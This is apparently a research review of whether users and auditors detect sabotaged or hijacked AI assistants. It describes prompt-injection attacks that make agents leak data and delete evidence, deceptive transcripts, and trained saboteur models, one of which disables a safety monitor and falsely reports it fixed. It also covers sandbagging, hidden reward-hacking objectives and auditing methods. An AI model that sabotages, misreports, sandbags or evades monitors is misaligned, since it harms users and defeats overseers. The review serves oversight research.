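Developers also increasingly use agents, which can write and run code across a whole project. *Coding With AI* (2025) distinguishes ordinary AI-assisted coding, where the developer stays closely involved, from agentic coding, where the developer hands over substantial tasks. In the most extreme form, "vibe coding", people do very little besides prompt the AI. Experienced developers mostly reject this, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). They plan the work and supervise the agent, partly because customers depend on their software. Supervision should catch an agent that builds the wrong thing, but it may miss subtler sabotage, since the reviewers who missed MD5 were also reading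 the code carefully enough to comment on it.

Agents probably make covert sabotage harder to notice. The developers in Oh and colleagues' study worked with a few lines at a time, whereas someone supervising an agent may face hundreds of lines and read only some of them. Suppose people spot 21% of the flaws in the code they read, as reviewers did with MD5 when they had no hint. On average, about four flaws would get through before they caught one if they read all the code, and about 23 if they read a fifth of it.

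An agent can also write and run the tests, so the developer may first see the code alongside a report that every test passed. If someone has sabotaged the agent, those tests are no more trustworthy than the code. The developer also has less reason to open the web pages and official documentation that protected people in the poisoning experiment. Flaws in that experiment became more common as the tool did more of the work. Agents do even more of it, although nobody in the experiment used one.

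Some tools now suggest changes without being asked. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) points out that earlier research on how developers handle AI-written code mostly studied code they had requested. Developers who request code have at least some idea of what should come back. With an unrequested edit, they have to work out its purpose before they can judge whether it belongs.

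## Experiments with hijacked agents, and whether warnings help

Users spend less time judging what an assistant writes when it acts for them instead of answering them. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" When an agent replies to an email, ranks applicants or books a ride, its user mostly wants to know whether the job is finished, so an attacker who hijacks the agent only has to make it look finished.

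The harmful step may never appear on the screen. In one attack that Li and colleagues built, a malicious email reaches someone whose agent manages their inbox. The email contains instructions for the agent to collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker, and then delete both the attacker's email and the reply.

Asking the agent what it did may not help. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests in which agents that carried out a harmful step almost never told the user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users must either rely on the agent's report, which may be inaccurate, or read the record of its actions. The record can be wrong too. In a small study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant believed a log that listed three additions to a shopping cart, although the agent had made only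 two.

People watching an agent tend to look only where it is working. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. They did half the tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing the other half. Watching helped them avoid the manipulation in ten of the 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they failed to notice any manipulation 66% of the time when watching, compared with 59% when working alone. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones."

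### Nine compromised agents

In the largest of these experiments, Li and colleagues built a set of simulated workplaces called HAT-Lab. They recruited 303 people online, of whom 89% had a degree and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent, without knowing that the researchers had compromised it.

| Task | What the agent did | What could reveal it |
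|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" | Reading the letter |
| Choose a job applicant | Moved one applicant up the ranking | Comparing the résumés |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | Inflated the patient's score | Adding up the answers |
| Assess a programmer's code | Misjudged its quality and security | Reviewing the code |
| Answer a question from the web | Stopped searching and invented citations | Opening the citations |
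| Suggest a software package | Recommended a malicious one with a familiar-looking name | Looking up the package |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Put the user's health details in the flight booking | Reading the booking |
| Reply to emails | Leaked personal information and deleted the evidence | Watching the agent work |
| Choose a ride | Added $10 to one company's fare | Looking up the fare |

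Most of these attacks were prompt injections, such as white text on a web page or an invisible layer in a PDF. The flight booking is an exception, because the agent carried over health details from the previous task, a privacy fault that nobody planted to harm the user.

Everyone also received one of three warnings. One group saw a single disclaimer at the start. Another saw a small reminder beside every answer. The third saw an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing.

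The figures given earlier, 8.6% for noticing something unusual and 2.7% for correctly describing the attack, are for people who got the disclaimer. The share who noticed something unusual rose to 20% with reminders and 25% with alerts. The disclaimer did so little partly because only 24% of those who got it said they had seen it.

The paper presents these figures as shares of participants, but they seem to be shares of tasks. Its tables list 183 people in the disclaimer group, and no whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%. The group did 549 tasks, and 47 of those is 8.6%. Elsewhere the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. So most individual attacks went unnoticed, but more than a quarter of participants apparently sensed a problem at some point in the session.

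The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. Its text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60, and only the sizes in the tables fit the percentages. Balanced assignment, which the paper describes, is unlikely to produce groups that uneven, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The gap between the disclaimer and either of the stronger warnings is too large to put down to chance. The smaller gap between reminders and alerts, 36 tasks compared with 45 out of 180 each, could be due to chance.

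One passage describes the 2.7% as a rate of noticing and compares it with 17.2% for alerts. Like the 2.7%, the 17.2% is presumably the rate of correct identification, since 25% noticed something. If so, alerts helped people identify the problem as well as notice that there was one.

Even the low figures may be too high, partly because they count "unsure" as noticing. The sample questionnaire also reveals the attack at the end, with a question about how serious it is, so anyone who had completed one questionnaire had reason to answer "yes" or "unsure" on the next.

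Every task used a hijacked agent, so some of the improvement with alerts may have come from general suspicion. The alerts were also unrealistically accurate, because they appeared when the output really was suspicious. A real warning system would miss some attacks and interrupt legitimate work. Even with these alerts, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks.

### The cost of checking

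How much the alerts helped depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Reply to emails | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choose a ride | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the verification effort described earlier. A user who gets an alert about a cover letter can reread the letter in a minute, and "Universität" stands out. Looking up a fare takes longer, and a user whose agent has deleted the incriminating emails may have nothing left to check.

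When people had only the disclaimer, problems were no easier to detect in the cover letters than in the rides. A check that takes little effort seems to help only once something prompts people to make it. In the earlier formula for rare sabotage, an alert can raise c, the share of outputs that people check, but it does little to raise s, the chance that a check reveals the problem.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. One group did both the cover letter and ride tasks, and another did both the web and email tasks, so differences between people cannot explain the gaps within each pair. But if the alert group split evenly, each percentage in the last column describes only 20 people. On that assumption, participants noticed 18 of 40 attacks that were easy to check and six of 40 that were hard to check. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the researchers picked these four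 tasks as examples from nine and did not measure how long checking took.

Knowing that a mistake would be serious did not make people check. They rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time, even though checking it only required adding up the scores on a depression questionnaire.

### Showing people what an action will do

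Many agents ask permission before doing anything consequential, but an accurate request can still hide the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can catch the problem only by connecting the request to a much earlier step.

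Their experiment included honest cases, which HAT-Lab did not. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. The researchers varied how much information came with each request. For d′ in the table, a hit is refusing a harmful request and a false alarm is refusing an honest one.

| Information in the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Honest requests approved | Median time | d′ |
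|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.77 |

People who got more information refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, so some of the improvement was general wariness. But d′ also rose, so they got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the gain came from simply giving people the relevant facts. Spelling out the combined effect, as in "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but with 20 people per version that difference could be chance. Spelling it out made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps.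 In those cases, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either version.

The most informative prompt took people 17 seconds longer than the short one, which would add up to almost half an hour a day for someone who receives 100 prompts. The volunteers' only job was to review requests, and half of those requests were harmful. People who are busy with their own work and rarely see a harmful request would probably do worse.

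A clearer display can also give people false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record of an agent's work to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, twelve people found errors faster, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable, and a hijacked agent's approach can also be reasonable apart from one step.

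### Who notices, and whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues looked for characteristics that distinguished people who noticed the attacks. The strongest was finding the output inconsistent with their expectations. People who found this inconsistency noticed something unusual in 24.3% of tasks, compared with 6.9% for everyone else.

This is hardly a prediction, though, because people answered both questions after the task, and an output that defies expectations is almost by definition unusual. More surprisingly, people who found the output inconsistent still reported nothing unusual about three-quarters of the time. They may have thought the agent was just not very good, which is sensible because agents that haven't been hijacked often do poor work too.

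Participants' confidence in their own abilities did not predict how often they noticed problems. Before the tasks, about 75% were very or extremely confident that they could identify problems in an AI's output. This group noticed something in 8.0% of tasks, compared with 8.9% for less confident participants. People who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than those who said they checked less. Previous bad experiences with AI seemed to help a little, as participants who reported them noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for the others.

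The smaller differences deserve little weight because the paper's figures are inconsistent. This analysis implies that people noticed something in 75 of 909 tasks, but the results for the three warnings add up to 128. Initial trust makes no difference in this analysis, but in another, the people who noticed an attack had started out significantly less trusting.

The paper's most striking claim is the "Expert's Paradox": that technical experts are worse at noticing attacks than other people. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and take for granted the process that produced it. Experts did notice slightly less with each kind of warning:

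| Warning | Technical experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminders | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alerts | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The paper reports no statistical test of these differences. The first row is consistent with 14 of 207 tasks for the experts and 33 of 342 for the others, and a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The two groups may also have faced different attacks, because the researchers gave the coding and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. In the task of suggesting a software package, no expert noticed the attack and 8.1% of the others did, but that difference is probably only about three people.

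A more controlled experiment suggests the opposite. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed all the automatic checks. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no difference.

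These results are compatible if expertise helps people notice only the kinds of flaws they have learned to recognize. A good programmer can see that code mishandles refunds, but programming skill doesn't help them find a hidden note in a résumé. Even on coding tasks, security specialists did not clearly outperform other developers in the poisoning experiment. Being good with computers is therefore not much protection, though the evidence doesn't show that experts are worse at noticing sabotage.

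People in the Python experiment went beyond the required checks in 65 of 71 cases, but in 23 cases their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. One program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. People could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, but not by rerunning the supplied example. In five cases, people produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. When they didn't fix the defect, they still rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

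### Reassurance and habit

A warning can also make people trust a compromised agent more. In HAT-Lab, people who had missed the attacks often reported that their trust in AI had risen, especially if they had received reminders or alerts. One IT professional said the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". Such users seem to take a warning as a sign that somebody is looking after them, and may then assume an agent is safe whenever no warning appears.

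Li and colleagues argue that people welcome the interruptions, because those who received alerts rated the experience highly. But among them, people who missed the attack despite the alerts rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than people who noticed something (3.96).

People also get used to warnings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, testers received a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users of the product normally refuse 3% of prompts, so testers late in a session refused the dangerous command only slightly more often than users refuse an average one.

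Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also weren't risking their own files. But the decline fits the experiments on rare targets and developers' own reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

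Some of this carelessness may come from approval prompts that people cannot usefully check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analyzes, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. Users seem to pay more attention when they can understand what they are approving. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents.

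People without technical backgrounds can be fairly discerning when prompts describe actions in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 such people to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who ruled on every action approved 40% of these seven and 94% of the actions the task required. That is a d′ of about 1.8, close to the best result in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But the day was short and the overreach frequent, so participants had much less opportunity to fall into a habit of approving actions than the coding testers did.

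Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. They mostly told the agent to ask each time, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions it asked about. A third group had a model screen out some of the prompts, and approved 46%. All three groups felt in control.

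Approving one of these actions doesn't always mean missing a problem, since some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the agent offered to buy. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. These people were at least partly judging whether an action would harm them. That would be reasonable with an overeager agent but riskier with a hijacked one, which can make a harmful action look useful.

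People who catch an agent out once may not stay alert for long. More than 90% of the HAT-Lab participants who noticed an attack after reminders or alerts said they would be more careful in future. Dissanayake and colleagues could observe how people behaved after such a discovery, because some of their tasks contained a defect that visibly failed the checks. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

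## Lay raters and specialist auditors judging suspect models

People who miss sabotage are usually busy with something else. Researchers can test how much people catch when looking for misconduct is their only task by asking them to judge a finished transcript. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, paying 420 people to answer questions from a pool of 1,886. For 306 of the questions, people read a transcript and answered "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" The rest tested reading, reasoning and knowledge.

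These raters had some advantages over ordinary users. They came from a pool of online workers who had tested AI models before, they could search the web or consult other AI tools, and nobody was trying to manipulate them personally. But they spent only about three minutes on each question on average.

### Three sets of transcripts

In the Hidden Agenda set, an AI tutor discusses a subject such as gardening while secretly trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant argues for a wrong answer to a factual question. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary office task, such as organizing emails, while secretly doing something harmful. Each set also contains transcripts that the researchers counted as honest. They removed the secret instructions and the models' private reasoning from all the transcripts because these made deception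 too easy to spot.

The paper gives conflicting sources for two of the sets, Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies. According to the appendix, they are conversations from Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities, which its researchers shared privately. But the main text cites two unrelated works with similar titles, apparently by mistake. Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera (2021), in *Web of lies*, studied how willing people are to spread false information in a network, and Phillips, Ng and Carley (2022), in *Hoaxes and Hidden agendas*, described a collection of Twitter posts about conspiracy theories. A reader who followed these citations would wrongly conclude that the raters had not judged AI assistants.

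The table compares how often the raters were right, individually and by majority vote, with how often GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right on the same questions.

| Transcripts | Share that were deceptive | Individual raters right | Majority of raters right | GPT-5-mini right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 67% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
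| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

Most of the transcripts were deceptive, so calling every assistant suspicious would score 64% to 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The raters clearly beat the higher baseline only in Hidden Agenda. In Web of Lies, the majority verdict was right on 44 of 60 transcripts, about four more than that baseline, which could be chance. In SHADE-Arena, the raters did much worse than the baseline and no better than random guessing. GPT-5-mini also fell short of the baseline there. In Hidden Agenda, the raters beat GPT-5-mini by one transcript.

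Voting helped only in Hidden Agenda. A vote amplifies whatever most raters already think, so it barely improves accuracy when individual raters are close to guessing.

### What the scores imply about hits and misses

These scores depend on both hits and false alarms, but they still imply a minimum hit rate, because the more often raters wrongly accused honest assistants, the more deceptive ones they must have caught to reach the same score. If the tested transcripts had the same proportion of deceptive assistants as the full sets, the majority caught at least 74% of them in Hidden Agenda and at least 60% in Web of Lies.

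This result is impressive because each deception had already worked on the original user. Xu and colleagues counted a Hidden Agenda transcript as deceptive only if the user had done what the tutor secretly wanted, and a Web of Lies transcript only if the user had abandoned a correct answer or become much less sure of it. Outsiders with a few minutes and a reason to be suspicious recognized most of these deceptions. Some of the original users may also have had doubts and gone along anyway, as several participants in the laptop study did.

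The honest transcripts may have made Hidden Agenda too easy. To create them, the researchers kept the opening of a real conversation and had another model with no hidden aim write the rest. Raters were probably comparing tutors who made an odd request with tutors who only taught. It would be harder to tell a malicious link from one an honest tutor had recommended.

SHADE-Arena has the opposite problem. It counts a run as honest if the agent finished its ordinary task but not the harmful one, so an agent that tried to do harm and failed could count as honest, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. This can't explain the whole result, because even if raters called every one of these "honest" runs suspicious, they would still have missed at least 37% of the successful sabotage.

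### Familiar fraud and routine harm

Xu and colleagues also read the transcripts on which the raters and GPT-5-mini disagreed. In Hidden Agenda, people were better at recognizing social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up information or access). For example, they noticed when a tutor kept steering the conversation toward a researcher's email address. The model was better at recognizing technical threats, such as a suspicious link that the tutor presented as a learning resource.

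In SHADE-Arena, people caught behavior that resembled everyday fraud or misconduct, such as manipulating social media or emailing inappropriate material. They missed harmful actions within routine operations, such as allocating the wrong amounts. These actions don't look alarming on their own, so a rater can catch them only by comparing each action with the agent's instructions.

These patterns come from a fairly small number of transcripts, but they fit the earlier experiments. People in the laptop study doubted advice when they could picture the danger, and HAT-Lab users rarely discovered an inflated fare. Asking people to judge every transcript, like the HAT-Lab alerts, gets them to check but helps them much less in finding problems that take knowledge or effort to see.

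A second opinion from an AI might help, since people and models seem to miss different things. In SHADE-Arena, the raters and GPT-5-mini disagreed on 60% of the transcripts, and one of them had to be right each time. But it is hard to know which one, because across the three sets the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

### Two kinds of help

The researchers tried two ways of helping raters with the questions the model was least confident about. Only 17 of the test questions in this part of the study were about deception, so the results are rough. Without help, the majority of raters was right on nine of them.

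In the first method, new raters saw the model's most likely answers, with brief reasons, before giving their own. The majority was then right on 13 of the 17 questions, though the improvement could be chance. In a slightly larger set of deception questions, the suggestions corrected the majority's answer in six cases, and the assistant was guilty in all six. The raters' usual mistake may therefore have been to dismiss real misconduct as harmless. However, across all subjects, when the model's suggestion was wrong, people adopted it 61% of the time.

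In the second method, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in, and passed the rest to people. It then combined the answers. The method got none of the 17 deception questions right.

The model broke the subject matter of each case into smaller questions instead of breaking down the question of whether the behavior was suspicious. In one conversation, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model produced ten questions about matters such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved funds to an unauthorized account. The model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered them all confidently without asking people anything.

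Guessing would have got about half of the 17 right, so a score of zero suggests that the combined answers often didn't address suspicion at all. Better instructions might fix this, and Xu and colleagues suggest asking whether each part of a transcript seems suspicious. Even then, splitting may hide harm that comes from a combination of steps, as when the invoice agent filled an innocently named file with private data and then asked to send it.

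### An audit of saboteurs that did not hide

Specialist auditors can create situations that tempt a model to misbehave, instead of waiting for misbehavior to occur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but not to evade audits. They also prepared two versions without the sabotage training.

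An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of five models were saboteurs. The auditor judged all five correctly, rating each of the three saboteurs more than 97% likely to be one and each of the other two less than 50% likely. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

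Some of the evidence was blatant, but a user who read only the final messages would have missed it. One saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI output for signs of danger. It deleted the signs the program was supposed to look for and reported that the program was fixed. Another wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, but then refused an improper request, apparently suspecting a test.

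The auditor also had far more material than a user would. Someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day would need seven months to collect 2,100 answers, and few of those questions would give the assistant an opportunity like the broken monitor.

Even so, the automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It scored individual transcripts well, but its averages and overall summary hid the incriminating ones because all five models sometimes behaved oddly. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Users may make the same mistake as the agent if they judge an assistant by their general impression of it.

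Treutlein and colleagues expect that models that made only subtle, innocent-looking mistakes would be much harder to catch. No single transcript would incriminate such a model, so auditors would have to compare its average performance with what it is capable of. The researchers have not seen their automated agents make this comparison well.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditors have also had some success with models that do try to hide. A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues used a model trained to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what its developers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. These teams knew there was something to find and had specialist auditing tools.

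Human audits are hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer can't take the same test again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as constant flattery, were mild. Others, such as inventing citations or secretly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, would count as sabotage if someone had planted them to harm users.

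The auditor could make ten guesses about each model's behavior. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

The chat result comes closest to what a determined user could achieve, though few users would know that something was wrong or get ten guesses. Success varied greatly with the behavior. The auditor found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. It rarely identified models that praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed them but treated other people normally. As with a backdoor, an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic sees nothing unusual.

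Asking a model whether it has a hidden goal is easy and might expose a careless saboteur. Many of these models readily admitted their goals after their initial training, but they rarely did so after further training to hide them. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

All 56 models had something to hide, so the experiment can't show how often the auditor would accuse an honest one.

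### When auditors accuse the honest models

False accusations were a serious problem in a test by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, or sandbagged. Another team had to identify those two. Because sandbagging can be detected only by comparison, the auditors also had a weaker model that they knew to be honest.

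The auditors had far more access than a user has. They had the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and could measure what happened inside each model as it ran. They could also read and change every system prompt. They spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase of the main game and up to 80 on the second, when they could also train the models.

| Stage | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly accused |
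|---|---|---|
| Practice game with simpler models | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Main game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Main game, with training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase of the main game and two in the second, while tossing a coin would average two and a half. In the first phase, the only model they described as fit to deploy was one of the two sandbaggers.

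One of the honest models was a copy of the weaker model that the auditors already trusted, padded with extra parts that made it look larger without changing what it did. The auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging above 90%. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so they found some of its ordinary failures suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. They may have overstated their confidence, since they could win only by giving sandbaggers a score of at least 90%. But the case shows how strongly expectations affect whether people see a failure as deliberate. Users could likewise mistake ordinary failures for sabotage if they expect a famous assistant to be excellent, or overlook sabotage if they expect little.

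Training was the most useful method. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct solution to a test question restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagger that the auditors had trusted. They ran out of time to try the method on the task where the other sandbagger underperformed, though later analysis suggests it would have worked. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers could still use the training as a precaution to remove sandbagging, without knowing whether a model had been holding back.

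Users can't do any of this because they see only the assistant's outputs. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports very little success with methods that rely on outputs alone. It adds that the promising methods need more access than outside evaluators often get, let alone users.

The main game involved only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't provide a general detection rate. The opposing team also built its models to fool auditors. A model that developed its own reasons to underperform might be easier to catch, because it would probably have to reason about when to do so.

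People find both sabotaged models and sabotaged work hard to judge. In *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases*, human auditors with AI help had about two hours to examine the code behind a research result, and they knew there was a 50% chance of sabotage. They would rank a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The gap between users and auditors

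The table compares the people in these studies with the HAT-Lab users who saw only a disclaimer.

| Who was judging | Looking for misconduct? | Access beyond the finished output | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT-Lab users | No | None | As long as the task took | Noticed something odd in 8.6% of tasks |
| Xu and colleagues' raters | Yes | None | About 3 minutes per question | Majority right on 42% to 83% of transcripts |
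| Anthropic's auditor | Yes | Private reasoning and about 2,100 test transcripts | 2 hours | 5 of 5 models right |
| Sandbagging auditors, main game | Yes | Weights, system prompts, internal activity and, later, training | Up to 240 person-hours | 2 of 5 models right |

The results measure different things, so they aren't a ranking of skill. HAT-Lab, for example, had no honest agents, and its users weren't judging whole transcripts. In the last two rows, the sandbagging auditors had over a hundred times as many working hours as Anthropic's auditor and could look inside the models, yet they did much worse. The most likely reason is that their opponents worked hard to fool them, whereas Anthropic's saboteurs made no attempt to hide. How carefully someone conceals sabotage may matter more than how much time and access the auditors have.

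Paying attention helps when the misconduct is recognizable. A user who occasionally stopped to ask whether an assistant's request was suspicious might catch some of what Xu and colleagues' raters caught. That habit would help much less against harm within routine operations, and almost not at all against an assistant that only performs worse than it could.

Users do have the one advantage of seeing the assistant in real use. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model might recognize an audit and behave well until it ends, or sabotage only when it is certain the situation is real. Auditors would then have no sabotage to find, and users would be the first people with a chance to notice the harm.

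## What users of deployed assistants have noticed

Most participants in the experiments used an assistant for a single session. Users of real products might notice more, because they may use an assistant for months, they have their own work at stake, and they can compare experiences with strangers online. Companies have occasionally changed their assistants in secret, or had someone else do it. They have also released bugs that made an assistant worse, which are natural experiments on whether users notice a change and how they explain it.

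### Changes that were hard to miss

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

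People noticed quickly because the answers were plainly unrelated to their questions, even to someone who knew nothing about South Africa or baseball. One user also got a clue to the cause by asking Grok why it was obsessed with the topic. SpaceDaily reports that Grok attributed this to instructions from its "creators at xAI". Chatbots' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable, but xAI confirmed that the instruction existed. The company called the change unauthorized and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), said that the change had bypassed its review process.

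A more careful saboteur would have limited the instruction to questions about South Africa. The podcast would then have received its statistics, and people who asked about South Africa might have mistaken the slant for Grok's ordinary view.

Grok's outburst that July, described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), was just as conspicuous and also followed a change to its prompt. By then xAI had published Grok's system prompts, as The Decoder (2025) notes. Outsiders can now check those prompts for bad instructions, as long as they are the ones Grok uses.

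In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. This was not sabotage, but it suggests that people may welcome a harmful change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small number of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, realized by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

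The early users' approval came from measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. A sabotaged assistant that pleased its users would do well on these too. OpenAI's account also doesn't distinguish between what the company learned from user complaints that weekend and what it learned from its own monitoring, so it is unclear how much users contributed to the quick discovery.

At least one outsider looked for the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and compared it with the one used after the rollback. The prompts differed in ways that could explain the flattery. However, OpenAI mainly blames how it trained the update, and says it edited the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, so some of the differences may have been part of the fix.

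### Deliberate changes that people found by reading

In July 2025, an intruder added instructions to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that works inside a popular code editor, telling it to wipe data. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that Amazon included these instructions in an official release on July 17. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times by then, though not all would have had the affected version.

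Amazon did not know about the intrusion until security researchers reported the problem on July 23, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). The company released a clean version the next day.

We can't judge how vigilant users were from their silence during those six days, because the attack never worked. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. If it had run, users would probably have noticed the missing files, but only after the damage, and some might have thought the assistant had made a mistake.

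A 2026 case comes closer to subtle sabotage. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with software that would recognize requests for help developing cutting-edge language models and weaken the model's answers without telling the user. The system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, listed possible methods, including rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. For requests about cybersecurity or biology, by contrast, the user would see a notice that a weaker model was answering.

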